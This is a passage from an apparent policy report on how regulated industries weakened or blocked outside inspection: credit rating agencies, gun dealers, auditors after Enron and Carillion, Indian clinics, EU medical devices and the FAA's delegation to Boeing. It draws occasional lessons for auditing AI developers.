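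The agencies' influence is clearer in what happened to another part of the same law. Since 1982 an SEC rule had protected the main agencies from the liability that other experts bear when a company quotes them in the official documents for a sale of securities. Congress abolished the exemption in July 2010, so a company now needed an agency's consent to quote its rating, and an agency that consented could be liable.

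The agencies refused to consent. This threatened to shut down part of the market, because SEC rules required issuers of asset-backed securities, which pay out from pools of loans, to disclose any rating on which a sale depended. Ford's finance company had to interrupt a planned sale of securities based on car loans (Asset Securitization Report, *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*). On 22 July, an SEC director announced that issuers could leave ratings out of the documents for six months (Cross, 2010, *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*).

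Four months later the agencies were still refusing, and SEC staff extended the relief "pending further notice" in a letter of 23 November, *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010). The staff explained that registered sales could not otherwise continue, and that registration gave investors useful protection. Hamilton (2011) reported the Massachusetts attorney general's complaint that the SEC had defeated the intent of Congress. Ten organisations and individuals were still asking for a reversal in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022).

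This move is not among the eight in the table. The agencies withheld a service that the regulator's rules had made necessary, much as striking doctors withhold care. The French and Swedish governments had weakened doctors' strikes by making it cheaper for patients to see doctors who cooperated, but the SEC had no comparable substitute for the agencies. If only a few firms can audit AI developers, those firms could have similar power over their terms of work, including their liability for mistakes.

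### Firearms dealers

Opponents can weaken an inspection system after it has become law, as happened with the inspection of American firearms dealers. The Gun Control Act of 1968 required dealers to hold a federal licence and keep sales records, which federal agents could inspect during business hours. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 limited routine inspections to one in any 12 months, though agents could still visit more often for some purposes, such as tracing a gun in a criminal investigation.

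The National Rifle Association had campaigned for the 1986 law for years. The law's supporters argued that agents harassed honest dealers and prosecuted people over paperwork errors. The chairman of the House Judiciary Committee opposed the bill and could normally have kept it in committee. Supporters bypassed him with a discharge petition, which brings a bill to the floor if a majority of House members sign it. A committee therefore can't reliably block a bill that a determined majority wants.

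Congress added more restrictions in the 2000s through riders, which are clauses attached to spending bills. These are often called the Tiahrt amendments, after the congressman who sponsored them. One restricted the release of data linking guns from crimes to the dealers who sold them. Another stopped the federal firearms bureau from requiring dealers to count their stock regularly, which would have helped them notice missing guns between inspections. Riders attract little attention because a legislator who objects to one must be willing to hold up the whole spending bill. They usually expire with the budget, but Congress later made the ban on compulsory stock counts permanent.

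A lack of funding limited inspections even more than the law did. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2004 that the bureau was inspecting about 4.5 per cent of dealers a year, so visiting them all would take more than 22 years. Repealing the annual limit would have made little difference to most dealers unless Congress also paid for more inspectors.

Legislators who supported the restrictions may have been responding to gun owners as much as to dealers. The National Rifle Association had a large membership of gun owners, many of whom cared enough about the issue to vote on it. It also offered them private benefits such as magazines, which is how Olson thought a large group could organise.

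### Evidence of a veto

Rules also fail because they are badly designed, because time runs out or because most legislators oppose them. Showing that organised interests stopped a rule therefore requires some idea of what would have happened without them. The best evidence is a comparison in which the opponents' access changes and little else does. Such comparisons are rare. France in 1958 offers one, but it is imperfect because the new constitution also strengthened the government in other ways.

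Without a comparison, the order of events can help show whether companies influenced a decision. If a committee chairman supports an audit bill, meets the companies and then removes the audits, their influence is a plausible explanation. It is less plausible if he already opposed the audits, as Dodd had opposed Franken's board. Drafts can show whether he adopted the companies' wording, though he may have done so because it was better. It is also relevant whether people with nothing to gain raised the same objection.

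An official's own explanation can be stronger evidence of influence than lobbying expenditure. SEC staff wrote that they were extending the relief because the agencies would not consent and sales would otherwise stop. This shows that the refusal affected the decision, but proving capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense would also require showing that the public was worse off than if the SEC had let the market close until the agencies gave in.

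A blocked rule is hardest to detect when officials never propose it because they expect opposition. Lobbying records may then be empty, and the best evidence is in the officials' own plans. The Swiss insurance office said it was designing its 1961 reform to avoid a referendum, but few governments are so open.

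## What happened when governments tried to make company auditors independent?

In 2000, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt tried to stop accounting firms from selling consulting to the companies they audited. He later admitted that he had given way to the industry, describing how members of Congress had pushed him into a compromise.

Since the 1930s, US law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have an independent accountant check their accounts. The company pays the accountant, much as an issuer pays for its own credit rating, and may also buy other services from the same firm. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* (2000) reported that consulting and similar work brought the five largest accounting firms more than $15 billion in the US in 1999, about half of their revenue, up from 13 per cent in 1981.

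### Why an auditor might stay silent

Suppose an auditor finds an error that the company's managers want to leave in the accounts. Let R be the auditor's yearly profit from the client and T the number of years it expects to keep the client. Let q be the amount by which objecting raises the chance of losing the client, p the chance that someone later exposes the error, and L what exposure would cost the auditor in lawsuits, fines and reputation. Staying silent pays if

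q × R × T > p × L.

A hypothetical auditor earns $1 million a year from an audit and expects to keep the client for ten years. Objecting to the client's accounts raises its chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points. If it stays silent, it has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, which would cost it $200 million. Its expected loss is $5 million if it objects and $10 million if it stays silent, so it objects. If it also earns $3 million a year from consulting for the same client, its expected loss from objecting rises to $20 million, so it stays silent.

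The main reform proposals each change a different part of this sum. A ban on consulting lowers R. Mandatory rotation, which forces a company to change its audit firm after a set number of years, limits T. With two years left, the auditor in the example would risk only $4 million by objecting, even with the consulting work. Inspections raise p, and stricter liability raises L. If independent directors rather than managers hire the auditor, q should fall.

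The partner in charge of an audit may make a different calculation, because the whole firm shares the damage from a scandal while the partner's career can depend on one client. Arthur Levitt said in a 2002 Frontline interview that the energy company Enron was probably the only account of the senior partner at its auditor's Houston office.

### Levitt's proposal and the compromise of 2000

Levitt told Frontline that he first took his plan to the leaders of the five firms. Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers agreed to try to work with him. KPMG, Deloitte and Arthur Andersen told him they would fight the plan in Congress and the courts. The industry hired at least seven lobbying firms. According to Salon (2002), it also flew in Senator Ted Stevens's personal accountant to lobby him. Stevens chaired the Senate committee that controlled spending.

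In April 2000, three leaders of the House committee that oversaw the SEC, Tom Bliley, Michael Oxley and Billy Tauzin, sent Levitt a long list of questions. They gave him two weeks to reply and wrote that his answers would help them decide whether to hold hearings. Levitt said the letter tied up his agency for weeks. Some members also told him that SEC staff could not expect to be paid as much as other financial regulators while he pursued the rule.

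Ten members of the Senate Banking Committee wrote that Levitt had not shown a need for the rule. He responded by privately showing committee members fraud cases the SEC was preparing, including one involving Waste Management, a refuse company that Andersen audited. He said nobody changed their mind. Near the end of the session, members of Congress warned him to expect a budget rider that would either cut off the SEC's funding if it went ahead with the rule or delay the rule until he had left office.

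Levitt had already given way to such a threat once. In the mid-1990s he urged the private body that sets American accounting standards to drop a plan to count stock options as an expense, because he feared Congress would end the body's independence. He later called this probably his biggest mistake at the SEC, because he had come to think Congress was unlikely to act.

Audit clients also wrote to oppose the new rule. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent a letter in September 2000 praising his company's arrangement with Andersen. According to PBS, David Duncan, the Andersen partner on the Enron account, had secretly helped write the letter after consulting Andersen's lobbyist. An official who counted such letters as independent evidence of clients' views would have overestimated the support for the firms' position.

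The three firms eventually offered a compromise, which Levitt accepted. The rule of November 2000 restricted several non-audit services, such as some valuation work, but still allowed firms to install computer systems for audit clients. It also required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for non-audit services.

In its published explanation, the SEC attributed the changes to almost 3,000 comment letters and four days of hearings. Levitt told Frontline that he would not have compromised without the threats from Congress. He was speaking after Enron's collapse and so had a motive to blame others, but documents support part of his story. The SEC Historical Society lists a letter of 2 November 2000 in which Oxley suggested a compromise.

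The role of campaign money is less clear. In *Who Killed the SEC's "Double-Dipping" Rule?*, an article in an advocacy magazine, Cray accused 13 senators who opposed the rule of taking money from both Andersen and Enron. But he could not show that they would have supported Levitt without the money.

The opponents also had a reasonable argument, because in 1999 only 4.6 per cent of the five firms' public audit clients paid them more for consulting than for the audit. But that share had roughly tripled in two years, so Levitt could argue that waiting would make the problem harder to fix.

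### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in separate entities it had set up for that purpose. In 2000, it had paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Levitt believed that the consulting had compromised the audit. But a consulting ban might not have saved Enron, because the audit fee alone gave Andersen a strong reason to keep the client. Weak accounting standards and a compliant board also contributed to the collapse.

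Senators' attitudes changed within weeks. In January 2002, senators who had shown little interest in Levitt's proposal two years earlier listened to it with "rapt attention", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Renewed Call to Redo Accounting*. But the full Senate had not voted on a strict bill by Senator Paul Sarbanes by late June, when the telecoms company WorldCom disclosed that it had misreported $3.8 billion of expenses. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 less than three weeks later. On 30 July, President Bush signed the final version, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, named after Sarbanes and Oxley, the congressman who had signed the letter to Levitt.

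The Act banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients, including the computer work that Levitt had conceded. Auditors could still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approved. This committee, made up of independent directors, also took over hiring and paying the auditor. Section 404 required auditors to check a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud.

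Congress also ended the profession's self-regulation by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects the firms' work and can punish them. At most two of its five members may be accountants. Fees on public companies and brokers pay for the board, so it doesn't need yearly funding from Congress, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget.

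Companies still paid their own auditors and could keep the same firm indefinitely, although the partner in charge had to change every five years. Congress asked for a study of whether to require companies to change firms as well.

### How mandatory rotation failed in the United States

The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, delivered the study in 2003. Large audit firms had told it that rotation would raise the cost of a first-year audit by more than 20 per cent. The office advised waiting to see how well the other reforms worked. Much of its evidence came from surveys of audit firms and their clients, who had reason to emphasise the costs.

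In August 2011 the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) published a paper asking whether it should require companies to change audit firms periodically, perhaps after ten years or more. Its inspectors kept finding serious faults in audits, and it suspected that some auditors were too reluctant to challenge their clients. But it acknowledged that it had not shown that long relationships caused the faults. It received more than 600 letters, most of them opposed to mandatory rotation.

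Congress acted before the PCAOB had proposed a rotation rule. The JOBS Act of 2012 exempted many newly listed companies from any future rotation requirement. In 2013 Robert Hurt, a Republican, and Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, introduced a bill to bar the PCAOB from requiring rotation at all. In the House debate, Hurt warned of "serious negative consequences for American businesses, investors, and consumers" (Congressional Record, 2013).

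The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 52 to 0, as Accounting Today's *House Committee Passes Bill Preventing PCAOB from Imposing Audit Firm Rotation* reported. The full House passed it 321 to 62 in July. Republicans voted 211 to 0 for it and Democrats 110 to 62, according to The Accountant.

The Senate never voted on the bill, so the PCAOB kept its power to require rotation. But in February 2014 its chairman, James Doty, said it had no active project on the subject. Since 2017 its rules have instead required auditors to disclose how long they have served each client. The House vote was probably not the only reason the PCAOB backed down, because many of the letters were hostile and the evidence was weak.

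### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

In 2025 House Republicans put a clause into a large budget bill that would have closed the PCAOB within a year and given its work to the SEC. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. The vote is weak evidence of support for the clause, because the bill also covered taxes and much else.

The Senate can pass budget bills by a simple majority, but only if their provisions mainly concern the budget. On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, decided that the clause did not qualify. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB elimination plan flies into Byrd rule wall in Senate* (2025), the clause would therefore have needed 60 votes, which its supporters had little hope of getting. The PCAOB's chair and the CFA Institute (2025), a body of investment professionals, had opposed abolition.

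The board survived, but the SEC has since cut its budget and replaced most of its members. *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (Newsfile, 2026) reports that the 2026 budget was cut by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called for less burdensome oversight. Eight days later, the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, as the board's new chairman, according to *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (Newsfile, 2026). His career gives him both expertise and ties to the industry, and does not prove capture.

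The new board has proposed withdrawing a 2024 rule that would require the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August 2026 it also planned to close the office that represented investors, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026).

Enforcement may not be weakening in the same way. In March 2026 the SEC was recruiting for its own group to pursue misconduct by auditors. The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the SEC might take over the PCAOB's leading role. The SEC's chief accountant complained that audit firms drag out PCAOB cases, which the law keeps confidential until they end. But in November the PCAOB reorganised its enforcement staff into five specialised units, according to *What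 PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026). As of 4 December 2026, the PCAOB was still separate from the SEC.

### What the European Union proposed and adopted

The European Commission began its reform after the 2008 financial crisis, in which banks failed or needed rescue soon after auditors had approved their accounts. Its 2011 proposal covered listed companies, banks and insurers, and went much further than anything the PCAOB had suggested.

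| Issue | Commission's proposal, 2011 | Law adopted in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of audit firms | After six years, or nine if two firms audit jointly | After ten years, though countries may allow 20 if the company invites competing bids, or 24 with joint audits |
| Consulting for audit clients | A ban on most services | A ban on listed services, and a cap on the rest at 70 per cent of average audit fees |
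| Audit-only firms | Compulsory for the largest firms | Dropped |

The large firms opposed both rotation and the break-up of their businesses. American accountants watched the European debate closely, and the American Institute of CPAs welcomed the House vote of 2013 as a message to American and European regulators. The final European law was diluted, but it still made rotation compulsory, which no American law has done. The Commission's strict initial proposal may have helped, because negotiators could make large concessions to the firms and still keep a substantial rule.

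### Britain after Carillion

Carillion, a British construction and services company, collapsed in January 2018. KPMG had audited it for 19 years, earned £29 million in fees and never qualified its opinion on the accounts.

Three reviews followed. Sir John Kingman recommended replacing the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees auditors, with a stronger regulator with statutory powers. The Competition and Markets Authority wanted the four largest audit firms to separate their audit and consulting operations, and most of the biggest companies to appoint a second auditor from outside the four. Sir Donald Brydon proposed making corporate auditing a separate profession, with a clearer duty to look for fraud.

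Successive governments accepted much of this but never passed the necessary bill. The Conservatives shelved it in November 2023. Labour revived it in 2024 and abandoned it in January 2026, according to City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to 'avoid' costs on firms*. By then, ministers had dropped or weakened three central proposals after lobbying, on tighter scrutiny of large private companies, shared audits and directors' liability, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Britse regering schrapt langverwachte hervorming accountancy* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

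Lobbying is harder to blame for the final decision. Ministers said that the bill would raise business costs, that audits had improved and that Parliament had little time. The accountants' institute publicly regretted the decision, as did the head of the Institute of Directors, who signed an open letter with ten others (City AM's *IoD boss joins criticism of Peter Kyle's U-turn on Audit reform*).

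The four largest firms also separated their audit operations from the rest of their businesses by 2024, under principles set by the FRC rather than a law. In July 2026, the director of a research centre on auditing described the latest official findings on audit quality as "consolidation" rather than faster improvement (Umesh, 2026, *FRC's latest audit quality review suggests consolidation, says CPIA*).

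The government still promises to put the FRC on a full statutory footing. But in September 2026 it began consulting on whether to exempt more medium-sized companies from audits (Salvador, 2026, *UK considers wider audit exemptions in company reporting overhaul*).

### Do rotation and consulting bans improve audits?

The firms argued that consulting did not corrupt audits and that rotation would replace experienced auditors with ones who did not know the company. Researchers have found some support for both claims.

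Mark DeFond and colleagues (2002) studied companies in financial distress, whose auditors must decide whether to warn that the business may not survive. Auditors who earned more from selling these companies other services were no less likely to give the warning. In the same year, Richard Frankel and colleagues found that companies that paid their auditors more for such services had more signs of manipulated earnings, but later researchers showed that this result depended on the statistical method.

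William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) studied companies that had to correct their accounts and found no clear link between corrections and buying computer systems from the auditor, the service over which audit firms had fought hardest. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor made fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor knew them better. Companies that bought other, unspecified services made more. Palmrose had earlier criticised Levitt's approach in *The Push for Auditor Independence* (Palmrose and Saul, 2001), but the other studies also give only mixed support for a broad ban.

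These comparisons share two weaknesses. A company that is growing or merging may buy more consulting and make more accounting errors, even if its auditor is honest. Researchers also see only the errors that somebody caught.

The best evidence on rotation comes from Italy, which required it for decades before the EU did. Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that new auditors charged 16 per cent less in the first year, although they worked about 17 per cent more hours, and then raised their fees by more than the discount. Audit quality was lower in the first three years than later, which supports the firms' argument about lost knowledge. But comparing early and late years under a rotation rule cannot show whether Italian audits would have been better or worse without the rule, because even a long-serving auditor knew that a successor would look at its work.

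Changing the audit partner while keeping the same firm may be a better compromise. Clive Lennox and colleagues (2014) studied China, where partners must rotate and researchers can see the corrections that auditors made to companies' accounts before publication. Auditors made more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in a new partner's first year.

The evidence for inspections is stronger than the evidence for mandatory auditor rotation. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of American-listed companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that didn't. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings about failing businesses and reported more weaknesses in internal controls. A legislator who relied on this research would fight harder to protect the PCAOB's inspections than to require rotation.

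The firms' success against rotation is therefore weak evidence of capture, because the public may have lost little. The firms have a poorer case on consulting, because investors need to be able to trust an audit as well as receive a good one, and the studies of fees mostly do not measure trust.

### How long the effect of a scandal lasts

Levitt's plan and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act addressed the same conflict of interest little more than two years apart. In 2002 the accounting firms still had money, allies in Congress and technical knowledge, but legislators now had more to fear from angry investors than from accountants. The Enron scandal may not have been enough to get the Act passed without the WorldCom scandal. The law professor John Coffee (2012) used Olson's theory to explain why strict financial laws generally pass after a crash and organised firms then gradually weaken them as public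 interest fades.

The American record fits this pattern fairly well. Legislators wanted new rules for months rather than years, but the rules lasted much longer. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest public companies from the auditor's check on internal controls. In May 2026 the SEC proposed extending the exemption to about 81 per cent of reporting companies, which hold 6.5 per cent of the market's publicly traded value, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. Yet the PCAOB and the consulting ban are still in place 24 years after the Act, partly because repeal has to pass the same veto points that once protected the firms.

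Carillion's collapse had a weaker effect. Britain spent almost two years on reviews, and by the time ministers had a detailed plan, the pandemic and other business had taken priority. The EU took even longer to act after the financial crisis but did pass a law, so delay does not always prevent reform. There are too few cases to say precisely how long reformers have to act.

Acting quickly is also risky. Roberta Romano, a law professor, argued in 2005 that Congress had passed Sarbanes-Oxley in a panic and ignored research that cast doubt on the consulting ban. Reformers can reduce this risk by preparing and testing a proposal before a disaster, as Levitt had partly done, but passing it that early is much harder. In January 2026 the FRC's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, urged ministers to legislate in "peacetime" instead of waiting for another corporate collapse (Grogan-Fenn, 2026, *Regulation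 Regression*), but they dropped the bill the following week.

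## How have doctors, device makers and aircraft makers resisted outside control?

Doctors, device makers and aircraft makers often know far more about their work than anyone who might check it. They have used this to argue that they, or firms they pay, should do most of the checking. In the disputes over company audits, by contrast, few people doubted that an outsider could understand a set of accounts.

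### Medical licences and competition

Patients usually can't tell a good doctor from a bad one before treatment. States therefore require doctors to hold a licence, which guarantees a minimum of training. But licensing also limits the number of competing doctors, which lets licence holders charge more. Critics of proposals to license AI developers worry about the same effect.

Doctors and nurses in the United States have fought for years over how independently nurse practitioners may work. Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and treat many common conditions, and each state sets its own rules for them. In Georgia, according to Econofact, they must have a supervising physician and may face limits on what they prescribe. A nurse practitioner who wants to open a clinic there therefore needs a physician's cooperation, even though the clinic would compete with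 physicians.

McMichael (2017), in *The Demand for Healthcare Regulation*, compared state laws restricting nurse practitioners and physician assistants with what health-care groups spent on state elections. States were more likely to keep these restrictions when physicians' groups spent more, and more likely to loosen them when hospital groups spent more. Spending by nurses' groups had a smaller effect, and spending by groups that included physician assistants had almost none.

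Hospitals employ many nurse practitioners and can save money if doctors don't have to supervise them. So hospitals are an organised group with a reason to oppose supervision requirements, like the livestock farmers who held back the licensing of veterinarians in Stigler's data. McMichael concluded that his results fit the view that groups spend money on politics as an investment in policy, whereas Ansolabehere and his colleagues had concluded that most donors give to take part in politics. But physicians' groups may also give more in states where legislators already agree with them, so McMichael's results don't settle which view is right.

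The Mercatus Center's *Scope-of-Practice Laws*, from a think tank that generally favours less regulation, summarises research in which limits on prescribing by nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's check-up by about $16, or 16 per cent. The limits also raised doctors' wages and lowered those of nurse practitioners, but had no discernible effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. McMichael (2025), in *Scope-of-Practice Laws and the Practice Patterns of Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants*, found little evidence that nurse practitioners began to offer specialist services when states relaxed the rules, though doctors might fear that they would take on work beyond their training.

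These findings count against one kind of restriction on people who are already trained and licensed. They don't show that patients would be safe if anyone could practise medicine.

### India's Clinical Establishments Act

Indian doctors opposed the Clinical Establishments Act of 2010, which requires hospitals, clinics and laboratories to register, meet minimum standards and accept inspection. This law applied to the doctors themselves, unlike the rule that American doctors defended, which restricted their competitors. According to *Regulation and the medical profession* (2015), an article in Economic and Political Weekly, the Act grew out of a long patients' rights movement against poor conditions and badly qualified staff in small clinics, hospitals and laboratories.

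The Act at first applied only to Arunachal Pradesh, Himachal Pradesh, Mizoram, Sikkim and the centrally administered Union territories (India Code, 2010). It applied in any other state only if that state adopted it by resolution. Opponents who had lost in the national parliament could therefore try again to block it in each of those other states.

The Indian Medical Association, the country's largest body of doctors, called a national strike for 25 June 2012 against the Act and other reforms. Down To Earth's *Private doctors strike work to protest proposed legislation* reported that many private practitioners stopped work but most hospital doctors did not. Two months later the association was threatening to sue states that enforced the Act (Matharu, 2012, *Doctor in trouble*).

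Doctors won their clearest concession in Haryana, which prepared to enforce the Act in late 2017, about three years after adopting it. During a strike, the association's state president said the Act would "wipe out small and medium medical establishments", Medical Dialogues reported. On 15 December, private hospitals suspended outpatient services. The government then exempted hospitals with fewer than 50 beds, according to Millennium Post's *Opposing Clinical Establishments Act*, an opinion piece critical of the doctors. The exemption addressed the doctors' complaint about costs, but it also meant the Act didn't cover many of the small facilities that patients had campaigned about.

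In Uttarakhand, doctors also resisted the state's attempt to enforce the Act. In Telangana, the association objected after the government had approved the Act, and asked for strict enforcement of an existing state law instead. Its state president told the *Deccan Chronicle* that the government had consulted everyone concerned on the state law, but that the national Act contained clauses doctors did not accept.

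Maharashtra's government tried to bring the Act before its legislature in 2015, while doctors protested. More than a decade later, the state was still trying to replace its old nursing-home law, this time with its own bill. The association threatened a strike and a boycott of a health-care scheme, according to OC Academy's *IMA Threatens Strike Over New Maharashtra Healthcare Law* (2026).

In 2018, an official told The Pioneer that doctors' opposition had kept more states from adopting the Clinical Establishment Act (*States give Clinical Establishment Act cold shoulder*). Besides subjecting clinics to inspections, the Act requires them to follow official treatment guidelines and keep their prices within a government-set range. A doctor could accept inspections and still strike over price controls, so we can't tell from the protests how much doctors objected to inspection itself. The protests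 also don't show whether inspections would have improved care, which economists have tested with field experiments in clinics.

### Private certifiers of medical devices in Europe

Before a company can sell a pacemaker or breast implant in the European Union, a "notified body" must certify that the product meets the legal requirements. Notified bodies are mostly private firms, and because manufacturers choose and pay them, these bodies have much the same conflict of interest as company auditors. By 2008, European Commission officials knew that notified bodies were competing for business and routinely certifying new high-risk implants without seeing supporting evidence, according to *How Lobbying Blocked European Safety Checks For Dangerous Medical Implants*, an investigation by ICIJ, an international group of journalists.

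When the Commission suggested moving the assessment of high-risk devices to the European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs, it received about 200 responses. Manufacturers, trade associations, notified bodies, consultants and experts sent 117 of them, and health workers and academics sent 33. Industry and the notified bodies firmly rejected the idea, while doctors, academics, patients and consumers mostly supported it. Olson's theory would predict this imbalance in the number of responses, which made a count of them a poor guide to public opinion.

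In 2010 French regulators discovered that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The implants were prone to rupture, and more than 18,600 women in France alone had them removed. Several makers of all-metal artificial hips also stopped production because the hips were failing at high rates. Journalists then posed as a hip manufacturer and showed a Slovak notified body a design modelled on a recalled product, and the body gave it provisional approval.

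The European Parliament called for reform in 2012, but the Commission's proposal that year left certification with the notified bodies. The Commission argued that a central regulator would strain the EU's budget and hold back innovation. It also cited studies by the Boston Consulting Group, which had concluded that Europe approved devices faster than the United States and just as safely. The Commission's document did not mention that industry groups had paid for the studies.

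Dagmar Roth-Behrendt, the German Social Democrat who led the Parliament's work on the law, tried to restore central approval. Her draft of April 2013 proposed a procedure like the one for medicines. *Draft ENVI report calls for central authorisation for high-risk medical devices* (2013) reported that she had accepted arguments from the European Social Insurance Platform, among others. The Platform's members are social insurance bodies, so patients had some organised support.

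The industry replied with a campaign called "Don't lose the 3", which warned that central approval would delay new devices by three years. It featured an actor playing Florence, a patient whose high blood pressure did not respond to drugs and who supposedly needed a device that destroys overactive nerves near the kidneys. The campaign also claimed that the reforms would cost the industry €17.5 billion without making anyone safer.

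Three months after the Parliament voted, researchers completed an American trial of such a device with 535 patients. The device lowered blood pressure no more than a sham procedure did. Medtronic, the manufacturer, later blamed the trial's design, and US regulators approved a redesigned version in 2023. The campaign had therefore presented a promising technology as a proven treatment.

Eucomed, an industry trade association, had a better argument. Its chief executive said that nobody had shown how central approval would have prevented the PIP scandal, which involved an alleged fraud (MediWales (2013)). A company can submit a safe design and then use a different filling in its factory. Surprise inspections are a better way to catch such a fraud than closer review of the application. But the argument doesn't apply to the metal hips, whose faults lay in the design.

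In September 2013 the Parliament's health committee approved a compromise under which authorities could review some high-risk devices case by case. Eucomed called this central approval "in disguise", according to Medtech Insight's *EU Parliament Panel OKs Pre-Market Review Process Derided By Industry*. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the full Parliament weakened the plan further in October and that Eucomed welcomed the result as a step towards balanced rules.

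ICIJ attributes the outcome to lobbying, and Roth-Behrendt and her successor, Glenis Willmott, blamed centrist and right-wing members. Countries with many jobs in the industry, including Germany, Britain and Ireland, had also begun to side with it. Their governments may have needed little persuasion to protect those jobs.

The regulation that the EU finally adopted in 2017 kept the notified bodies and let manufacturers go on paying them, but it tightened the rules in other ways. Manufacturers had to provide better clinical evidence and monitor their devices more closely after sale, and every implant had to carry an identification number. Notified bodies had to make unannounced visits to factories, and expert panels would double-check some of their work.

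### How Europe began to loosen the new device rules

The stricter rules soon created backlogs because notified bodies had too little capacity and older devices needed new certificates, according to the law firm advisory Mondaq's *The EU Medical Device Shake‑Up*. The EU repeatedly extended its deadlines, partly to keep manufacturers from withdrawing products that patients needed. On 23 October 2024 the Parliament asked the Commission for urgent changes. The trade publication Citeline's *EU Regulatory Round-Up* credited lobbying with changing the Parliament's position.

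On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the EU's medical device rules. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), notified bodies would audit manufacturers every two years instead of every year, and could routinely do so remotely. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, though notified bodies would still review them periodically. Some devices would move to a lower risk class.

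In April 2026 the notified bodies said that the plan would increase risks to public health (Yeo, 2026, *EU Notified Bodies Say MDR/IVDR Proposals Would Carry Increased Risk*). They had sided with manufacturers in 2008 against a central agency that would have taken over their work, but this time they opposed manufacturers over a plan that would reduce it. Both positions fit their financial interest, but they may still be right about the risks, since they see more applications than anyone else.

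The Parliament's health committee backed its version of the revision on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Members insisted that safety standards should not fall. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December and can then begin negotiations with national governments. The 2017 rules therefore remain in place as of 4 December 2026.

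### Aircraft makers that check their own designs

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. For decades the FAA chose individual employees to act on its behalf. In 2003 Congress told it to set up a system for authorising whole organisations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers*.

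The FAA created that system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in 2005. A company with an ODA runs an internal unit that checks whether its designs meet the safety rules. The company selects and pays the unit's members, and the FAA oversees the unit. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reported that the transport department's inspector general had raised concerns about that oversight for years before the 737 MAX crashes.

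Boeing wanted the FAA to delegate more certification work, arguing that the agency's slowness made it harder to compete with Airbus. According to International Business Times, which summarised a New York Times investigation, Boeing helped write a report that congressional aides consulted while drafting the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018. Boeing also tried to persuade Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington State, where it builds many of its aircraft, to introduce language requiring the FAA to give up control of many parts of certification.

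President Trump signed the Act in October 2018. According to a statement on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, it reversed the burden of proof, so that the FAA must leave a check to Boeing's unit unless it can prove that it needs to do the check itself. But the U.S. Code shows that the Act also required the FAA to inspect the work it had delegated and to create a central office to make its oversight consistent.

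Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. According to the U.S. *House Report 116-579*, flight-control software called MCAS activated when it shouldn't have on both flights and pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover.

The FAA had never fully analysed MCAS. Boeing played down the system's risks and later made it more aggressive without giving the agency a safety assessment of the change, according to a New York Times article archived by News Sniffer. The FAA had certified the MAX under the old rules, according to the same article. Boeing's success with the 2018 Act therefore cannot have caused the crashes, but it shows that Congress was relaxing supervision just before the public learned how badly that supervision had already failed.

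After the second crash, regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Congress shifted its focus from speeding up certification to improving safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a spending and pandemic relief package. The Act required the FAA to take back more responsibility for overseeing aircraft design and to restructure its arrangement with Boeing, according to Business Traveler's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*. The FAA must now approve each member of a company's ODA unit, and the company faces penalties if its managers interfere with the members' work.

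The FAA still delegates some certification work to manufacturers, but it now adjusts how much. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, which clear individual aircraft to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it gave back part of that power, and Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

### Could regulators do the work themselves?

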